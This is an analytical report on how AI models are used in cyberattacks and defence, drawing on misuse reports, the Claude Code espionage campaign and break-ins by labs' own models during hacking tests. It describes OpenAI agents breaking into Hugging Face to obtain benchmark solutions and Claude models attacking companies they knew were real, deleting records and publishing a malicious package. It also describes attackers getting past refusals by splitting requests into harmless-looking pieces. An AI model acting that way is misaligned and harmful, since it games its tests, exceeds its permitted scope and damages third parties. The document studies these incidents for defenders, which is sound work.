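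The largest gap in these reports is misuse of open-weight models, which an attacker can run on a private computer with no account for anyone to monitor. The person who attacked schools through their print-management software in August 2026 used such a model. Attackers also switch between companies' models, so each developer may see only part of an operation. OpenAI found that users of Chinese-language accounts had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and had also asked it what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor.

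Stolen API keys make monitoring even harder. An API key is a code that lets a business's software use a model and bills the business for that use. An attacker who steals the key can use the model for free, and the requests appear to come from the business. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

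Misuse reports therefore give only a minimum for how many attackers use AI in a particular way, though they are good evidence that attackers can do it.

### From "vibe hacking" to a state-linked campaign

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. The company called the method "vibe hacking", meaning that the attacker sets a general goal and leaves much of the detail to the AI. A person still directed the operation closely.

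The campaign Anthropic disclosed that November was larger and used less human labor. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating its extent while banning accounts. It confirmed a handful of break-ins.

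The attackers had built software that gave Claude one task after another and kept track of the results. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

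Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. It cited the speed, number and pattern of requests, but did not explain how it turned these into percentages. The percentages also measure labor more than control, since a two-minute decision to attack a government agency can matter more than hours of scanning.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools and wrote little malware of its own.

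Anthropic concluded from this case that less experienced groups with fewer resources might now be able to carry out similar attacks. The case is weak evidence for that conclusion, because Anthropic described the group behind it as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Anthropic's cases from 2026 support the conclusion much better.

### The dispute over the espionage case

Critics questioned Anthropic's account as soon as it came out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had given a peak rate of thousands of requests per second. The corrected version described thousands of requests, often several per second, which is fast for a person but far slower than first stated.

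The more substantial objection was that nobody else could check the report's claims. The 13-page report names no victims and gives no evidence for blaming the Chinese state. It also lacks technical indicators, such as internet addresses or malware samples, that other security teams could use to search their own records for the same attackers.

Anthropic published no indicators, though the group must have used some servers and accounts. Anthropic had notified the authorities and shared information with industry partners and some of the affected organizations, and an attacker who uses common tools leaves fewer distinctive traces to publish. Neither fact explains why it published no indicators at all.

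Anthropic has since become more open. Its September 2026 report lists internet addresses, domains or malware names for several cases. Outside sources partly support its account of one case, a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that links the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group, and Microsoft had described one of the attacker's methods in July.

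Indicators of compromise can help confirm that an attack took place and who was behind it, but not that AI did 80% of the work, because the evidence for that is in the attackers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic could let an independent auditor read those conversations confidentially, which would allow the claim to be checked without exposing victims.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein compared each account owner's actions with those listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions.

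Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About two-thirds used it to help develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network after breaking in. Their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The risk score combines the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. Guru and colleagues add these parts instead of multiplying them, so that an account with working malware but no known victim still gets a meaningful score. The score therefore helps identify which accounts deserve attention, but it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

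The study's main finding is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their scores draw partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so improved classifiers could make similar attackers look more dangerous. But the researchers also saw more low- and mid-skill attackers using Claude inside live networks, which better detection alone would not easily explain.

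Anthropic's choice of which accounts to study could matter as much. It banned more than these 832 accounts and studied those with enough detail to classify. Suppose that the first half had 100 such accounts, 33 of them at medium risk or higher. If Claude then became better at refusing simple requests, some low-risk accounts might leave too little activity to study. If 41 of them dropped out of the sample, the share at medium risk or higher would rise to 56%, even though the number of those accounts stayed at 33.

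The espionage group received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in having built software that let Claude carry out one stage after another. Defenders who judge attackers by the variety of their methods could therefore underestimate such a group. The case also suggests that attackers could gain a lot from better software around a model even if the model did not improve.

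The researchers end their post by predicting that AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Their data can't support or contradict this, because every account they studied belonged to a suspected attacker.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, the method the Chinese group had built for itself was available in free attack software, and Anthropic had seen it spread to criminals and lone activists. The table compares the most informative cases with the two from 2025.

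| Operation | Disclosed | Scale | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion ("vibe hacking") | August 2025 | At least 17 organizations | Directed the operation closely |
| Chinese state-linked espionage | November 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Russian espionage | September 2026 | More than 20 organizations targeted | Chose targets and adjusted automated workflows |
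| Suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters crime group | September 2026 | A software provider and about 200 of its customers | Very little, as AI agents did nearly all the work |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | September 2026 | About 50 organizations targeted | Built tools, reviewed results and took part in some break-ins |
| French-speaking hacktivist | September 2026 | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | One person managed a team of AI agents |

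The hacktivist's campaign is the best evidence that AI has reduced the number of people an attack needs. One person broke into a third of the targets, which were mostly European political parties, media organizations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and built a search engine for the stolen personal data. That success rate was probably higher than the Chinese group's, but the difference is weak evidence of progress, because a think tank's website is usually easier to break into than a major technology company.

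The Russian case is the most worrying for defenders. Security products recognize malware partly by features of known malware, so an attacker whose malware is detected normally has to spend time rewriting it. This group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concluded that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", although it qualified its claim that attackers could outpace new detections with "at least in theory". Defenders can still watch for suspicious behavior, which is harder to disguise than a file.

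Another group ran AI agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These were the attackers' own findings, and some may have been false alarms, which are also a common problem for defenders who use bug-finding agents. False alarms are less of a problem for attackers, because one real flaw can be enough and they don't have to write a patch.

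Anthropic found no use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in any of the cyber cases. It attributes this to safeguards that greatly limit what those models will do for an attacker. Attackers may also have used the models undetected, or had little access to them because Anthropic restricts Mythos. The attackers in these cases did their damage with weaker models, so keeping the strongest ones from them did not prevent it.

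The company also wrote that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, as attackers did before AI. But the attacks now cost less, because AI did much of the work that used to require a skilled team. Published tests of AI models concentrate on exploits and could fail to measure much of this change.

### OpenAI's reports on malicious use

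OpenAI's reports have been more reassuring. The first, published with Microsoft in February 2024, found that OpenAI's models gave state-linked hackers only limited help beyond existing tools. According to Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, OpenAI's June 2025 report covered ten cases, four of them probably from China, and described AI as a "force multiplier" for the company's own investigators.

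By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scams and propaganda operations. It found "no evidence of new tactics" in the cyber cases and wrote that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods. Russian-speaking criminals, for example, used ChatGPT to write and debug parts of malware. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

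This is only partly reassuring. The refusals forced the criminals to do more of the work themselves, but OpenAI acknowledges that they still got useful pieces. Attackers can also do more harm without learning anything new. If AI lets a gang send ten times as many convincing phishing emails, the gang can find more victims with its existing tactics.

The October report compares harmful and protective uses, which is unusual for a misuse report. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. This is encouraging about how people use ChatGPT, but it doesn't mean that ChatGPT prevents three times as much fraud as it enables. A scammer can use one conversation to write a message that goes to thousands of people, while each person who checks a message protects mainly themselves. OpenAI also can't count scammers it doesn't recognize.

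OpenAI's later reports have concentrated on other kinds of misuse. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence operations. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described propaganda campaigns from Russia and Iran. Neither report is mainly about breaking into computers, so they can't show whether OpenAI's 2025 finding still holds.

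There is evidence from other sources that attackers were using OpenAI's tools for break-ins. In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a beginner had breached 14 companies with Claude and OpenAI's programming agent. The agents did most of the work, although the hacker left serious gaps of their own. By August, OpenAI was much more alarmed about attackers, but the main example in Brockman's essay that month was a break-in by OpenAI's own models.

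### Google's and Microsoft's changing descriptions

Google's wording changed more than OpenAI's. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers no longer used AI only to save time but also deployed malware that used AI to change its behavior while it ran.

The next edition took a more cautious tone. Summarizing it in February, Hultquist (2026) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that attackers had begun to "experiment and slowly incorporate AI into their operations". State-backed hackers mostly used Gemini to write code, research targets, look up known vulnerabilities and get help after breaking into a system. APT31, a group linked to China, was experimenting with agents that could automate its reconnaissance. Google also found criminals selling Xanthorox as an independent AI model, although it relied on open-source tools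 and on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. This suggests that commercial developers can detect some of the underground market, because part of it runs on their models.

Three months later, in May, Google described attackers' "industrial-scale application" of AI. That edition covered the AI-built zero-day, which could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but their mistakes probably hindered them. Google reported the flaw, and the software's maker released a patch.

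The case supports more than one view of whether AI favors attackers or defenders. It was a milestone for attackers, because AI had helped them build a working zero-day exploit. It was also a success for defenders, and Google said its discovery may have prevented the attack. But the criminals' own mistakes, which more careful attackers would not have made, may have limited the harm as much as Google did.

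Google's September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, warned that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate their attacks, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The November edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), said in its title that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". On the same day, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and presented the company's AI security product as a response.

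Within about a year, Google has announced a new phase, an industrial scale and a threshold in attackers' use of AI. All three descriptions could be accurate, but they don't measure how fast attackers were changing. The share of Mandiant's investigations that involved AI agents in each period would make that much clearer.

Microsoft's reports give a better idea of ordinary attacks because they start from the incidents its products and investigators encounter. Its 2026 Digital Defense Report found that attacks run largely by AI were still rare. Anthropic wrote that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations in its September report. This is compatible with Microsoft's finding because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and warned that they were not typical. The study of 832 accounts is closer to Microsoft's finding, since few of those attackers used Claude to move through a network.

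### The same cases as comfort, warning and sales pitch

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had found no new tactics, and Anthropic described a "fundamental shift" in November. The two companies had seen different attackers, but their criteria also differed. OpenAI looked for abilities that attackers could not get elsewhere, while Anthropic focused on how much work AI did with little supervision. By September 2026, Anthropic was making both points, writing that the techniques were familiar but the economics had changed.

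Attackers' reliance on familiar techniques is good news for defenders, because multi-factor authentication, quick patching and limits on what each account can do should still work against an AI agent that uses them. But Anthropic, like Ezra and Zhang, expects cheaper attacks to reach targets that attackers used to ignore, so organizations that neglected these measures may be more exposed.

A ban is also only partly reassuring. The company has noticed the attacker, sometimes after weeks of activity, and closed the account, but the attacker may continue with another account, a stolen key or a competitor's model.

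In its espionage report, Anthropic also used the case to argue for giving defenders more AI. It defended continuing to develop models that attackers can misuse this way on the grounds that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It said its own investigators had used Claude to analyze the data from the attack.

The argument, like similar advice from Google and Microsoft, works well for a hospital or bank that already faces attackers who use AI. It works less well as a defense of releasing the model, because the group could not have used Claude if Anthropic had not released it. Anthropic can reply that the group would have used another model. That reply was debatable in 2025, when the group's software depended on one of the best programming agents available. It is stronger now that attackers can download capable open-weight models, but it still assumes that a substitute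 would have worked as well.

### Publicity, selection and the attacks that failed

Misuse reports are useful publicity because they present a company as vigilant and its models as powerful, and they often lead to a recommendation to buy or use more AI. In its coverage of reactions to the September report, The National (2026) cited one person on X who complained that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them uncritically.

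It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive behind these reports and to ask for evidence, but that motive is a poor reason to dismiss the cases. The reports also include details that a marketing department would probably prefer to leave out. Anthropic, for example, admitted that attackers had fooled Claude with a false story about who they were, and that Claude invented results. Defenders would also be worse off if companies published nothing, because they would learn about new methods later.

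Selection is a bigger problem for anyone using these reports to judge whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Companies choose cases that are new, serious or instructive, so the published cases will look more alarming than everyday misuse. The reports also leave out attackers who were never caught, and they may be the most skilled. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

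The reports also leave out most of what AI does for defenders. A company that counts banned accounts usually can't count the attacks that failed because a target had used AI to fix a flaw or because an AI system had flagged a strange login. Even when a company stops an attack, it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise, which is why Google said only that it "may" have prevented one. The number of misuse reports could therefore grow even if defenders were gaining more from AI than attackers.

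### Figures that would show a change in the balance

Telling whether break-ins are rising requires both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 serious attempts in a year and defenders stop 90% of them, which leaves 100 break-ins. The next year, both sides have better AI. Attackers make 5,000 attempts and defenders stop 97%, which leaves 150 break-ins, an increase of half. A misuse report would describe a fivefold rise in attacks, while a security vendor could truthfully advertise that the share of attempts that succeeded had fallen from 10% to 3%.

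The most useful figures would therefore cover attempts and outcomes in the same group of organizations over several years. Insurers and incident response firms could report how many of their clients suffered a break-in, how much each lost, and whether the attacker used AI. Separate figures for large and small organizations would show whether all defenders were gaining or only the best-funded ones. Microsoft's figures on how often people click phishing messages are among the few published comparisons of attacks with and without AI. They would be more informative if Microsoft also reported how many of those clicks led to a break-in.

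Comparing attackers' speed with defenders' is also useful. Anthropic described a criminal who went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Organizations that typically took two hours to notice and expel an intruder would often stop such an attack in time, while those that took two days would nearly always be too late. Investigators could publish the attacker's and defenders' times for each incident, along with whether the defenders had used AI.

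AI companies could improve their own figures without revealing any victim's identity. Anthropic could run its current classifiers on a random sample of activity from 2025 and 2026, as far as it has kept the records. If the rate of dangerous activity still rose, better detection could not be the reason. The companies could also report misuse per million accounts, because bans may increase only because a product has more users. These figures would still miss misuse of open-weight models, so readers would also need data from victims.

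## Break-ins by the companies' own models

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered the systems of real organizations while taking hacking tests. The testers had given the models practice targets, and no person directed the individual steps. The companies have much fuller records of these attacks than of attacks by criminals, because their own models carried them out. When a criminal misuses a model, its developer rarely learns what happened to the victims.

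### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, including material for testing AI. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the exploit-building benchmark ExploitGym with its usual safeguards against misuse turned off to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents taking the test got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to get them. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

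The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, using leaked login details and flaws they found themselves. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that they reached five datasets of test solutions. They could also have changed Hugging Face's code, but its reviewers found no unauthorized changes, and the models and software it offers the public were intact. The harm was small for that level of access, which a criminal could have used to try to tamper with software that many other organizations download.

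Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its test, and on July 20 it found that its agents held credentials Hugging Face already knew were stolen. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on July 21.

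OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed cyber tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again a day later. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

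OpenAI concluded that organizations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. It expects criminals to soon use groups of cooperating agents in attacks more sophisticated than this one. It also wrote that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that separating networks and limiting each account's permissions matter as much as before.

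The evidence is much better than in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case, because the attacking model's developer and the victim both published detailed accounts, and the stolen credentials matched. The security company CrowdStrike also checked OpenAI's main findings, though OpenAI had hired it as an adviser.

### Whether AI helped Hugging Face

Hugging Face credits AI with helping it detect and investigate the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that a language model sorts its security alerts, and that linking several of them exposed the intrusion. Its staff then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had touched and which actions were decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

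Detection worked less well than that account suggests. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their priority or combined them in time. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the AI linked the signals, but the alert never reached the on-call team. Either way, people learned of the attack late. By noze's daily counts, about two-thirds of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions took place on Saturday and Sunday, July 11 and 12. The security team cut off their network access on Monday, after the agents had reached the solutions they were seeking. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

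AI therefore helped the company understand the damage, and may have helped limit it, but did not prevent the break-in. Cheaper measures might have exposed the agents sooner. The training organization SANS notes that each of the agents' early probes was too minor to trigger a response. It recommends planting fake credentials and systems, which agents cannot easily tell from real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake credential, so a single attempt is a clear warning.

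When Hugging Face asked commercial frontier models to analyze the log, their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

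Brockman worried about open-weight models, but in this case one helped the defender. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to run one, while a hospital or school might have lacked both the computers and the staff. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards, and it advised other defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

### Claude's four break-ins

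OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic reported that three Claude models had broken into three organizations during capture-the-flag exercises. Irregular, which also ran some of OpenAI's hacking tests, had built the exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

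Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic said this case had the most serious impact of the three, and added in September that the model had deleted records. The model's written reasoning showed that it recognized the company was real but continued the attack.

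Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had run it by then. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. In the remaining case from July, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

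The two organizations that Anthropic had contacted by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's first search had missed the records of this incident, so the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

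Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. On September 9, it withdrew that judgment after rerunning parts of the tests with clearer evidence that the targets were real and finding that Mythos 5 often attacked anyway. The research model kept attacking in most reruns, suggesting that its earlier decision to stop was luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

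That correction matters a great deal for whether people can trust Claude, but less for the balance between attackers and defenders. The low level of skill required in the July cases matters more for that balance. Anthropic wrote that Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not exploit complex vulnerabilities.

### The Meta and Google cases

Meta confirmed on August 5 that its model Muse Spark had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems during a test. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. In its early statements, Meta named no victim and described no damage, so the case adds little more than another example.

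Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it guessed a password in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. Again, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Google said the model stopped each time once it determined that the company was real, and the model reportedly retrieved no information.

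As far as the public accounts show, Google did not discover these break-ins through its own monitoring. Irregular says it told the affected AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only on September 18, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) notes that Google had decided the incidents did not require public disclosure. Google reasoned that the model had caused no harm and had stopped. That standard is defensible for one company's incident log, but it would keep most evidence about what models can do to ordinary defenses out of public view.

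The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all arose from tests run by one contractor, so they are not independent evidence that each company was careless. They are more like an unplanned experiment in which models from several developers got the same opportunity and each broke into real organizations. In OpenAI's main case, by contrast, the agents had to exploit an unknown flaw before they could reach the internet, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) points out.

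### Brockman's inference from the incident

Brockman cited the incident, in which OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models, as a reason for defenders to act quickly. That conclusion follows only if ordinary criminals soon gain similar abilities, as he predicts, and if acting quickly protects defenders.

The statement about capability is well supported, because Hugging Face, unlike most practice networks, had a security team and AI watching its alerts. But the agents had advantages that a typical attacker lacks, including an unreleased model and a lot of computing power. OpenAI called the systems they entered "hardened", but noze describes a shared account that had far too much power because of a setup error. Hugging Face is also more exposed than most companies because it processes files that strangers upload.

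Anthropic's and Google's cases are less dramatic than Brockman's own example, but they better support his prediction about typical attackers. In the Claude incidents, a single model worked alone in each run. One of those models was an early version of Opus 4.6, in January. Microsoft reported a seven-month lag for open-weight models, so attackers could have had something comparable by August, when the print-management attacks on schools began.

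None of the cases shows how often criminals would succeed. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. In most runs the model had no reason to attack anything outside the exercise, so this is not a success rate. In a separate case, according to Willison (2026) in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and found unauthorized actions in 19 of 122 attempts. Those attacks failed, and in the most serious one a person publicly warned that the model's contribution to an open-source project contained malware. But the models had chosen those targets by mistake, so these failures don't show how a planned attack would turn out either.

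The list of published cases is also incomplete. In September, outside researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, and OpenAI had not disclosed it.

Criminals would face obstacles that these models did not. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior it reported in July. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure measures how often a model misbehaves on its own, so it is reassuring about accidents but is weak evidence about crime, where a person would order the attack. A criminal would also continue after discovering that the victim was real, whereas Gemini stopped.

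There is even less evidence about defenders. Hugging Face is a single case, and nobody can know how the weekend would have gone without its AI tools. OpenAI had some of the world's best models, yet it took six days after the attack ended to notice something was wrong in its own test. In June its software had issued an alert, but people misjudged it. More AI would not necessarily have fixed that, although a system able to halt a test automatically might have.

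Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos wrote in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that OpenAI's case was more about containment than about an attacker. Sophos also described the case as early evidence that ordinary security measures work against AI attackers. The case only partly supports this. Cutting off network access ended the attack, but the agents had got that far because some ordinary measures were missing.

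Brockman's advice to hurry still holds despite these objections, because it does not depend on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." An attacker can now use an account with too many permissions, which might have gone unnoticed for years, to take over a company's internal network in a weekend, so fixing it this month matters more than it used to. But much of the urgent work the incidents point to does not require a stronger model, such as replacing leaked passwords, reducing what each account can do, and making sure someone responds immediately to an alert on a Saturday.

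## Who gets the strongest cyber models

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their best hacking models, which they would have little reason to do if they were sure that wide access would help defenders more than attackers. These restrictions are better evidence of the companies' beliefs than their forecasts are, because turning customers away costs money. But the restrictions mainly show what the companies fear in the near future, since both still expect defenders to win eventually. A company may also restrict a model for other reasons, such as to avoid blame for an attack or, as Schneier suspected of Project Glasswing, to attract publicity.

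### From withholding Mythos Preview to pausing releases

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, along with $100 million in free credits. According to *Claude Mythos #2* by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic monitored how partners used the model but did not block their requests, because a filter against building exploits would also have stopped legitimate security work. It planned to block such requests in any general release.

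Anthropic wrote on May 22 that it would release models of this class to everyone once it had "far stronger safeguards". It released a public version, Fable 5, in June, weeks after writing that no company had strong enough safeguards. Fable 5 had added limits on cybersecurity work, so Anthropic widened access to the model's general abilities while still withholding much of its hacking ability. The release therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had stopped worrying about attackers.

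Anthropic had its first models of this class in February. Amodei wrote in October that by waiting until June to sell them generally, the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as reported by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. He was defending the company against a critic and had reason to emphasize the sacrifice. Still, Anthropic gave up several months of general sales of a leading model, which makes publicity a less convincing explanation for the restriction.

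Security professionals can request more access than the public gets. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which was running by May, turns off certain safeguards for people who do legitimate work such as researching vulnerabilities or testing a client's defenses. The program covers only specific kinds of work that both attackers and defenders do. A separate Anthropic program supplies its models to the consulting firms, security companies and equipment makers that operators of power grids, water systems and factories already use.

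On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

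The pause suggests that Anthropic thinks general release is becoming riskier as models improve, and that safeguards good enough for one generation may not be enough for the next. The pause is only partly evidence about hacking, because Anthropic also screens for other dangers, such as attempts to make biological weapons, and Amodei did not specify in that passage which classifiers fell short. But Amodei (2026) also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the same systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

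### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, sorts users into tiers by how much the company trusts them, what they need and how many other people their work protects. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can reduce how much a user can use a model, move them to a lower tier or remove their access.

In August 2026, OpenAI reorganized access to its models for cyber work into two tiers under the name Daybreak. For ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, filters around the model screen requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue removes the filters for approved defenders, who can then use the model to review code, analyze malware or investigate a break-in. Daybreak Red is for specialists who build exploits or attack systems with the owner's permission. It offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer requests.

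GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. In one example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that decrypts a browser's cookies without triggering the Mac's usual permission prompts.

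The Red tier's main benefit seems to be fewer refusals rather than greater capability. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws and under ExploitBench's standard conditions. OpenAI is therefore withholding help that its ordinary model could often provide, which suggests it believes giving everyone this help would do more harm than good for now.

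The scheme depends on judging people correctly, because a criminal and a professional tester may ask for the same code. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use and requires legal statements about the work. Since September 1, it has also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an approved account much harder to steal.

Many organizations can benefit from the models without applying for access, because approved partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, can use them in their own products and services. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access to the model stays with the partner, and the safeguards can include logs, human oversight and agreed limits on what to test. This arrangement suits a hospital with no AI specialists if it can afford the partner's services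 or qualifies for OpenAI's subsidies.

Google also reaches defenders through products. A business that buys CodeMender gets proposed patches to review, and these are less useful to an attacker than a model that writes exploits on request. In its 2024 forecast, Google assumed that attackers would have worse access to AI than defenders, and schemes like these are an attempt to make that true. Google and Amazon also benefited from Anthropic's restrictions because they were launch partners in Project Glasswing.

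### How long the head start lasted

The case for restricting a model is that defenders can use it first to find and fix the worst flaws, leaving attackers much less to exploit when they eventually get a similar model. This works only if users install the fixes before then.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The leading open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers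 this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. These measurements support Brockman's estimate of "a few months".

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was released in February. But Mythos Preview was still far ahead, scoring 57.2% on ExploitBench compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. AISI cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

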